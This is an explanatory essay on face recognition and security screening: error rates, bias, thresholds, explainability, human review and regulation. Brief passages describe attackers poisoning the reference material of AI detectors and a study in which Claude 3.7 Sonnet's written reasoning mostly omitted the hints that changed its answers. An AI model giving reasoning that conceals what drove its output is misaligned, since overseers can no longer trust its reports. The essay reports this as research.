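The best programs are now very good at finding a face that is in the database. In 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% in a NIST search test, as ID Tech Wire reported in *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with 12 million people in the database. It also reported cutting its errors in matching visa photographs with border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. NIST ran the tests, but IDEMIA chose which results to highlight.

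To demonstrate the progress, Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first even when he searched with a photograph in full profile. He concludes that a search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. These conditions are demanding for police work, because a shop camera mounted near the ceiling may produce a poor image and the police seldom know beforehand whether the person is in the database.

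Ageing affects face recognition most in young people. One 2024 algorithm that Grother describes failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph was taken in their early teens and the new one ten years later. It did best with people between 30 and 60.

Poor images cause both missed matches and false ones. Blur, bad lighting and awkward angles make two pictures of the same person look less alike, so the system misses the match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that poor photography can affect some groups more than others, for instance when a camera under-exposes dark skin or isn't adjusted for a very tall person. Grother shows that two strangers may receive a high score when their faces are only a few dozen pixels across, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. So an officer can't assume that a high score makes up for a blurred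 picture.

False-match rates vary widely between demographic groups even when the photographs are good, so better cameras won't remove the differences. NIST says the likely reason is that developers trained the networks on too few faces from some groups and didn't train them to make the rates equal. Grother reports that one 2023 algorithm, at a single threshold, had a false-match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Both figures come from comparing people of the same sex, country and age group, who are harder to tell apart than people chosen at random.

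NIST also tests searches of a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a wrong person about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The database held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference. NIST warns against applying these ratios to other databases.

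The make-up of the database can matter as much as the network. In a simplified example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, they get about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men. Even a network with equal rates for all groups would produce more false matches for a group that the police arrest more often, because its members would appear more often in both the database and the search photographs.

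### The threshold as a policy choice

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so testing alone cannot determine it.

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is a real threat, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the agency acts, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA. If it does nothing, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. It should act when the second is larger, which a little algebra turns into

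*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the agency should act only when a threat is more likely than not. If it judges a miss 99 times worse, it should act when the probability of a threat is 1%, and at that level it will stop 99 innocent people for every real threat. The intrusion alarms that are real 0.2% of the time are below even that threshold, so acting on each of them makes sense only if a miss is about 500 times worse than a false alarm.

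That may well be true if "acting" means a quick automatic check, but it is much less likely if it means locking somebody's account for a day. C_FA depends on what the system does to the person, so one score should have several thresholds, with a low one for telephoning the administrator and a far higher one for suspending her. The system can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

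The formula requires a probability, and a network's score isn't one. NIST says so explicitly about face recognition, where one developer's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. An agency can convert scores into probabilities by checking its past cases. If 40 of the last 1,000 events that scored around 0.83 were attacks, then a score of 0.83 means about a 4% chance of an attack. But the conversion holds only while the base rate stays the same, and only if somebody found out what happened in all 1,000 cases, including those that raised no alarm.

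Few agencies write down C_FA and C_miss. NIST notes that operators often use the threshold their supplier recommends, though the supplier may have tested its software on a different population. Any threshold still implies a ratio between C_FA and C_miss, so whoever sets the threshold chooses that ratio, knowingly or not.

Police in the United Kingdom use facial recognition software to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. They raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads,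 and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the software, later published figures for a low threshold. Quinn reported that searches for people who weren't in the database returned a wrong face 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. In 10,000 such searches for each group, that would be 4, 400 and 550 people. The drop from 56% to 14% covers all possible matches, right or wrong, so it doesn't show how much the lower threshold helped detectives solve crimes. Working that out would require knowing how many of the lost matches were correct.

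Small changes to the threshold can have large effects. The Metropolitan Police figures for live face recognition are based on a threshold of 0.60. Computer Weekly reported that when the laboratory tested similar software in 2023, false matches increased at 0.58 and 0.56 and affected Black people significantly more often.

It matters who makes such decisions, because missed threats and false alarms can harm different people. A police force that misses a dangerous person faces bad press and an inquiry. A false alarm mostly harms the person officers stop, who has no say in the threshold. Officials in this position will tend to set C_FA too low even if they act in good faith. A company protecting its own network has a better incentive, since it loses money both when an attacker gets in and when its software locks out its own staff.

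Outside scrutiny could correct the imbalance, but in the British case it came late. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, heard only in late November 2025, and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government has since bought a new IDEMIA algorithm. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm has accurate settings with no significant demographic variation, but leaves later changes to the police "as a matter of operational policy". The police reversed the last correction, so it would be better for an elected or independent body to approve the threshold and publish the resulting error rates.

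### Why accuracy falls in use

Tests measure a system on past data. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), citing earlier work by Sommer and Paxson, reports that models trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the variety of real network traffic. Benchmarks contain a fixed list of attacks and a tidy sample of normal behaviour. When a company opens an office in Singapore, logins at three in the morning that used to come only from attackers may now come from its sales team, so an unchanged model raises more false alarms.

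The base rate can change too. A threshold that works at a football ground where police expect several wanted men will produce a much larger share of false alerts at a school concert. Blocking events can also spoil the training data. If a system blocks everything that scores above 0.8, the company never learns which of those events were harmless, and it trains the next version of the network on the detector's guesses as if they were facts.

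Attackers, unlike bad weather or a new office, deliberately try to defeat a detector. Axelsson noted that an intruder can gradually teach a system that learns normal behaviour to treat his activity as ordinary, perhaps by copying a few more files each night. He can exploit newer detectors that look up reference material and reason about it in other ways, such as by planting false entries in that material.

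A similar problem arises with faces. Grother describes "morphing", in which software blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. An accomplice uses the picture to get a genuine passport, and the other person travels on it. Programs that inspect only the picture can detect morphs made with a tool they were trained on, but do badly on morphs from unfamiliar tools. Comparing the passport photograph with a live one taken at the border is more reliable.

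An attacker can also exploit the network's arithmetic directly. Sharif and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed patterns on a pair of spectacle frames could make a face-recognition network identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich, a mistake no human guard would have made. Their strongest attacks required knowledge of the network's inner workings that outsiders usually lack, and a guard might well notice the spectacles. But a test on ordinary photographs would never have revealed the weakness, so an error rate measured on people who aren't trying to cheat is at best a lower limit on the rate for people who are.

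### Why a network cannot simply report its reasons

The one-neuron detector that scored the login is easy to explain because each input adds a known amount to the sum. With two failed passwords instead of four, for example, the score would have been 0.50 instead of 0.73. The sum fully explains the score, and the administrator could dispute any part of it.

A face-recognition network converts each photograph into a long list of numbers, and a second step measures how similar two lists are. The network is trained to produce numbers that distinguish people well, and in general no single number represents the nose or the distance between the eyes. An engineer can print every weight and every multiplication, but that record would run to millions of lines and contain no statement such as "the jaw matches". The network doesn't store reasons separately, so somebody has to construct any explanation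 afterwards with another method.

There are several ways to explain a network's score. A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affected the score. LIME, a widely used program, makes many small changes to the input, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the network near that one case. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "you would not have been flagged if you had made one fewer failed password attempt". A language model that does the sorting can also write out its reasoning in plain English.

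An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the score, and studies have found that many convincing explanations are unfaithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) scrambled the weights of trained image networks, destroying what they had learned. Some popular explanation methods still produced almost the same heat maps, so those maps can't have depended much on what the networks had learned. Other methods passed the test.

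Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately built a classifier that used race to predict reoffending. It detected the artificial inputs that the explanation programs generate and ignored race when classifying them, so LIME mostly attributed its decisions to harmless features. If a vendor has a reason to hide something, an agency that relies on such a program may therefore receive a clean report on a biased system.

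A model's written reasoning has a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early that year, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but well-written reasoning isn't evidence that the model used the reasons it gives.

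Counterfactuals are the most reliable explanations, because anyone with access can change the input, rerun the system and see whether the result flips. They are still incomplete, because many different changes may flip the same result and the vendor can choose the least embarrassing one. For decisions based on a few recorded facts, an agency may do better with a formula simple enough to read, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued. Such formulas often lose little accuracy on these decisions, but they perform far worse on photographs, so they are hardly an option there.

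None of these methods shows whether the flagged person is a threat. A faithful explanation of the administrator's alarm would list the failed passwords, the large copy and the late hour, all true. It would be useful to her because she could reply that she had been on holiday and that the copy was a backup. A man wrongly picked out by a face search can't reply in the same way to a heat map showing which parts of his face led to the match. His best answer is evidence from outside the system, such as a receipt that puts him in another town.

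## Whether people, machines or both together judge best

If a man disputes a false face match with a shop receipt, someone has to read the receipt. Most agencies promise that an officer or analyst will review the network's output before anyone acts on it, but this review helps him only if people can spot the network's mistakes. Researchers have compared human judgement with mechanical prediction since the 1950s, and their results give only limited support for relying on such review.

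### People against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected some 20 studies in which trained clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%, and the rest were roughly ties. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas a clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next.

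A formula can outperform an expert and still predict poorly. *Man and machine* cites a review of six tools that American courts use before trial. Given one defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court and one who didn't, the tools rated the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the best-known comparison in criminal justice. Judges in New York City decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and the law limits them essentially to considering whether he will return to court. The researchers trained a program on past cases (a large set of decision trees, not a neural network) and simulated its decisions. It could have cut crime, which they counted mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges gave too much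 weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and to jail low-risk people facing a serious charge. A second program, trained only to imitate the judges, also outperformed them, presumably because it copied their general policy without their inconsistency.

Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked 184 people and four algorithms whether each of 20 difficult pairs of face photographs showed the same person. On the same scale as the court tools, the median student scored 0.68, the median professional face examiner 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. The examiners had three months and their usual equipment. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. But the examiners and the algorithm judged the pairs independently, whereas in most police work the examiner starts from a candidate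 the machine has already picked.

Later evidence is more mixed. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. Automating only the decisions in which judges made such mistakes improved the results, while automating every decision helped or hurt depending on how bad one considers each kind of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used checklist, the Public Safety Assessment, would have wrongly labelled more people as risky than judges did on their own. By contrast, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of experiments with generative AI, found that AI alone significantly outperformed people alone on tasks that involve choosing between set options. Most security decisions are of this kind.

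### Outcomes that nobody observes

Comparisons like the New York one face the selective-labels problem. Researchers can check predictions only for defendants whom the judge released, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court.

A jailed defendant might have behaved worse if released than the released defendants with the same age, charge and record. The judge may have jailed him because of something that isn't in the file, such as a threat he shouted in the courtroom. In that case, predicting his behavior from theirs understates the risk he posed and makes the judge look needlessly harsh.

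Kleinberg and colleagues could get around part of the problem because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm detain the ten it scores highest. If seven of those ten had missed court, the algorithm's 80 releases include 11 no-shows, compared with the strict judge's 15. The researchers know all these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 90. For people whom even the most lenient judge jailed, they had to try different assumptions about who would have missed court.

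Security agencies have the same problem but can seldom use the same remedy. A border agency that turns a traveller away never finds out whether she would have broken the law, and customs officers find drugs only in the bags they open. If they open only bags that the network flags, nearly all the drugs they find will be in flagged bags, however many the network misses. Officers can correct for this by also opening a random sample of bags, whatever their score, and agencies can easily do the same with logins. An agency can't so easily admit a random sample of people whom its officers consider dangerous, and nobody would propose the equivalent for missile strikes. Claims that a network beats officers therefore deserve more trust when it screens luggage than when it screens people.

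### Putting a person and a machine together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

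The 2026 review found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that compare the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.35), by a wider margin than in the earlier review.

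Three of the experiments in the 2024 review used the same screen design and the same pool of participants for different tasks. Two of them show what was going on:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

The people with AI had the final say in both tasks. Those who knew birds well could tell when to overrule the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than guessing on their own, so they often overruled the AI when it was right. Across the whole 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

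An officer comparing two photographs of a stranger is probably in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. An administrator who can phone the user to ask about a midnight login is closer to the bird-watchers, because she can find out something the network doesn't know. In most of the experiments, participants had only the material the machine had, and they were often students or people hired online for small tasks. The averages may therefore understate what a well-equipped reviewer can do.

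Both reviews also pool very different tasks, and the results vary widely around the averages. The 2026 review covers only generative AI, so it excludes most of the classifiers that security agencies use. AI agents searched for its studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding an explanation or a confidence level to the machine's advice had no significant effect, but in the newer studies explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Giving the person and the machine different parts of the job is more promising. In the 2026 data, this was associated with better results on both comparisons, though studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too. A security team could let the network read every login and have a person only make the calls, instead of asking her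 to score the same login again.

### Advice that people follow or ignore

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged ten times whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, from features such as the tail's shape. They had seven or ten seconds, and part or all of a feature was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

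After receiving advice from an AI, people who knew the least about AI changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants had got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

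In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they report that the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of these easier rounds. When it was wrong, they estimate, using a statistical model, that the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

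The cadets also took account of how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for one with "extensive" testing as for one still in training, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the public's 52%, although the statistical model adjusts for that. They also took the test three years after the public did, when people had much more experience of AI.

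Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures are harder to interpret because the count appears to include people who kept a first answer that already matched the algorithm's advice, since the totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

Militaries have had fatal accidents both when relying on automated systems and when rejecting their output. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two incidents that killed three people. The organisation operating it routinely relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected a correct identification from the ship's system.

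Judges seem to ignore machines more than they defer to them. In the first randomised field trial of an algorithm in court, which covered 1,891 cases in Wisconsin, some judges saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation and others decided without it. Those who saw it followed it 70% of the time. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they wrongly detained or wrongly released people. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that the algorithm's influence shrank over the years. *Man and machine* concludes from such results that there is no sign of over-reliance among judges.

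This is encouraging about judges, but we can't infer much from it about an analyst with a queue of alarms. A judge has a hearing, a file and usually a lawyer on each side. The courts' tools are also mediocre, and people learn to distrust a mediocre tool. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst is therefore likely to check a case less closely if the network has been right about the previous 99.

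### How much a reviewer can remove

Because real threats are rare, a reviewer may receive 1,000 flags of which only 10 are right. Suppose she keeps all 10 and rejects 60% of the other 990. She clears 594 innocent people, which matters a good deal to them, but leaves 396 flagged alongside the 10 real threats. Only about 2.5% of the flags she confirms are therefore right.

| Share of false flags she rejects | Innocent people still flagged | Share of confirmed flags that are right |
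|---|---|---|
| 60% | 396 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 99 | 9% |
| 99% | 10 | 50% |

A reviewer would have to reject 99% of the false flags before a flag she confirmed was as likely to be right as wrong. Nothing in the experiments suggests that people working from the same data as the network can reject close to that share.

The reviewer may also clear some of the 10 real threats by mistake. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search simulated baggage scans for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the scans contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, apparently because they got used to finding nothing. At that rate, the reviewer would clear three of the 10 threats, and the agency would probably never hear of most of those.

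### Whether review rules protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require some form of review and found two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't catch an algorithm's errors and biases or make sensible exceptions, as the policies require. Second, he argues, requiring ineffective review therefore creates a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt systems that shouldn't be used.

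For example, a police force wants to buy a face-search program with a high error rate. When critics object, the force replies that an officer will check every match, and it buys the program. When officers arrest the wrong man, the vendor points out that its manual called the result a lead, and the force disciplines the officer who confirmed the match. Requiring an officer to check matches has given the people who chose the program and the threshold someone else to blame. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the decision and that the proposed review works. A democratically accountable body would then have to approve the system.

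One could reply that Green overstates the evidence, since judges often overrule algorithms and West Point cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as other young people. These findings count against the claim that people are hopelessly deferential, but less so against the claim that they are unreliable, because overruling the algorithm produced no measurable improvement in the Wisconsin trial.

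Review has purposes other than accuracy. An officer can listen to an explanation, notice that the suspect is 12 years old, or decide that the matter is too trivial to pursue. Even our mediocre reviewer clears 594 innocent people, who would stay flagged if a legislature abolished review because it works badly.

Green's proposal doesn't require abolishing human review. The dispute is about how much an agency may claim for a system because a person reviews its output, and Green's position is stronger. If review removes 60% of the false flags, the agency should say so and defend a system that leaves 396 innocent people flagged. Agencies usually haven't measured how many false flags review removes.

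### What a reviewer needs

Reviewing 1,000 flags takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, but less than three hours at ten seconds each. The manager who sets the staffing level therefore largely decides how good the review can be.

A human reviewer also needs evidence that the network didn't have. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some consistently beat the algorithm, seemingly because they made good use of details outside its data, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also had extra details, but they tended to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. So more information helps only if it is relevant and the reviewer knows how to use it. For face matches, the results of Phillips and colleagues suggest that the examiner should record her own opinion before seeing the machine's score.

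A reviewer who is allowed to refuse a recommendation can still be discouraged from doing so, like the airport officer who has to justify declining a recommendation but not accepting one. The agency could require the same short explanation for both, and guarantee that an officer won't lose her job for letting a real threat through in good faith.

Finally, the agency needs to record whether reviewers accept or reject each flag, and what happens afterwards. A reviewer who rejects 60% of flags may be using judgement or rejecting them at random, and the agency can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Agencies can also test reviewers by slipping in cases whose answers they already know. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A police force could do the same with false face matches, and publish how many its officers caught.

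### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many that police and border agencies use. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

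Article 14 covers authority and part of what independent judgement requires, but it covers much less of the time overseers need. A developer can supply a stop button but can't ensure that an officer has two minutes to consider a decision. The article also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, which was Green's main demand.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by searching a database for a face from a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers worked independently and each rejected 60% of the false flags, the 396 innocent people in the example would fall to about 158. In practice the drop will be smaller, because both reviewers look at the same two photographs and a resemblance that misled the first is likely to mislead the second.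 Requiring separate confirmation does at least prohibit the second officer from simply signing the first one's form.

EU or national lawmakers may waive the requirement for a second person if they consider it disproportionate in policing, border control, migration or asylum, where a false match does the most damage.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the same date for biometrics and migration, and mentions a grace period for some systems already on the market. The regulation also softened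 the Act's requirements on AI literacy, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, although Article 14 depends on reviewers who understand the system.

A border agency that installs a risk-scoring network in December 2026 may have until August 2030 to meet the EU AI Act's duties for such systems. That deadline covers systems that public authorities already use before these duties start, but the duties apply sooner if the design changes significantly. The Act's limits on live face recognition already apply, as do older data-protection rules on decisions made without any human involvement.

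### "A principal basis" at Homeland Security

American federal agencies already have a rule on AI, but an agency can avoid most of it by pointing to a human reviewer. The White House budget office's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including an assessment of the system's effects, training for its users and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency that can't adequately reduce the risks must stop using the system.

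The memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that many uses in law enforcement and biometrics meet this definition, but an agency's own officials may decide that a particular use doesn't.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration police (ICE) and the border agency (CBP), has used that power freely. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted the active uses in the inventory that the department published in January: 51 were listed as high-impact, 108 were not, and 46 were presumed high-impact but, in the department's judgement, weren't. For most of those 46, the department's reason was that the technology only supports a decision and isn't the principal basis for it. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is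 the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 law-enforcement uses among those the department did accept as high-impact.

One of the 46 is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which the software company Palantir built for ICE. The department says ELITE uses generative AI to help officers extract information from documents such as warrants and criminal records. The department also says ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and aren't a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on anyone.

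Press reports describe a more capable tool. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) summarises internal ICE material that the news site 404 Media obtained. According to that material, ELITE can fill a map with potential deportation targets, compile a file on each and score how likely the person is to live at a given address. The paper also cites later reporting and an officer's sworn testimony, which indicate that ICE uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where many potential targets live close together.

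These accounts conflict less than they appear to. An officer still has to establish whether someone may lawfully stay in the country, because a score for an address doesn't determine that. But the definition covers actions as well as decisions. If officers choose a street because of ELITE's map, the map is a principal basis for going there, and everyone on the street may be affected. How often officers do this isn't public. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's accuracy, the officers' training and the safeguards for human review are also unknown.

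The department made a similar argument about its Autonomous Surveillance Towers, which the company Anduril makes. Their cameras watch the border, and software judges whether a moving object is a person and alerts agents. The department's defence is that the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item" of a kind it has learned to recognise. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. (Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that campaigns against many of the administration's policies.)

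The department has a stronger case here than with ELITE. An agent can look at the picture, and if the "person" turns out to be a cow, the agent has only wasted a drive. Froude is still right about where agents go, since without the alert they would have no reason to drive to that spot. Froude also argues more broadly that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it. That is true, but it is too broad a standard, because it would make every AI output that an official reads a principal basis for something.

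Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out in discussing an earlier inventory that "a principal basis" for a decision only has to be an important factor, not the main one. The department has mostly read the phrase as "the sole basis".

The department could test whether an output is an important factor. It could give a sample of cases to officers who see ELITE's output and similar cases to officers who don't, as the Wisconsin court did with its judges, and compare what they do. If the officers choose the same streets either way, the department is right, but if their choices differ substantially, the output is an important factor and the safeguards should apply. In the published reasons that the press has quoted, the department describes the tool's function and cites no such test.

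The high-impact label doesn't guarantee much in the short term either. The department gives that label to Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents have used since May 2025 to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. FedScoop reports that in January 2026 ICE had not finished assessing the app's effects and had set up neither a fail-safe nor a way for people to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies until April to meet such requirements or stop using the system.

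In a later update of the inventory, CBP moved an identity app for travellers out of the high-impact category. FedScoop found that CBP gave no justification and had deleted its earlier risk-management answers. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the department has failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards. If agents stop someone because of one of these tools, that person can do little about the tool's classification. The memorandum states that it creates no rights for the public, and Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the department's decision on ELITE.

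## Moral arguments for and against handing over the decision

Accuracy tests cannot settle whether an agency should let a neural network decide whom to detain, because that is a moral question. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about it since the 1970s. Some of their objections depend on the network making mistakes, but others would apply even if it made none.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum was the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot best known for imitating a psychotherapist. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may sometimes get them right. But he objected that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

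His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People learn what matters in a human life by living one. A computer acquires its knowledge differently, so its intelligence stays alien to some human concerns.
2. Judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient requires an understanding of those concerns.
3. Nobody should have to accept a judgement from an intelligence that is alien to the matter it judges.

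He concluded that people shouldn't give computers these tasks, however intelligent the computers become.

The AI researcher John McCarthy read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied making that claim and repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He opposed machine therapy because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. He wrote that a surgeon needs some psychological distance to cut into living flesh but should still see the patient as a whole person.

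*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) gives the best reply to Weizenbaum. Moor argued that an informed outsider can be competent. A foreign doctor may treat a tribe's illnesses better than anyone in the tribe, and a computer that never catches an infection may still select the right antibiotic. Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant the machine's inner workings, we rarely know those of a human judge either. If he meant the justifications it offers, a computer might conceivably offer excellent ones, and we would have to read them before rejecting them. Moor would bar computers only from deciding what our basic goals and values should be.

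This refutes the words "always and necessarily". But Moor's main example was MYCIN, a medical program with about 200 written rules, which could report the rules it had actually applied. A neural network's explanation may not describe what produced its score, so reading the explanation is a much weaker check than it was in 1979. Weizenbaum's worry about the bases for computers' decisions is, if anything, harder to answer now.

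### Being judged as an individual

According to the argument from dignity, a person is entitled to be judged on her own conduct by someone who understands what the outcome will mean to her. A network compares her with other people and doesn't understand what a night in a cell is like, so it wrongs her by deciding her case, even if it decides correctly.

Greenstein's *Artificial Intelligence Destroyed the Rule of Law?* draws on a related idea in legal philosophy, that law treats people as rational agents who can follow rules, not as instruments to be manipulated. The woman at the airport got her score of 0.87 partly for buying a one-way ticket, which no rule forbade, so she could not stay out of trouble by obeying the law.

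Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is unconvinced. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human judgement also relies on generalisations, and that a designer can let a machine use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. An officer who distrusts one-way tickets is also generalising, and has less time than a machine to read the woman's file. Huq also finds "dignity" too vague to settle anything without a fuller theory, and cites a survey that found five different meanings of the word in the US Supreme Court's opinions.

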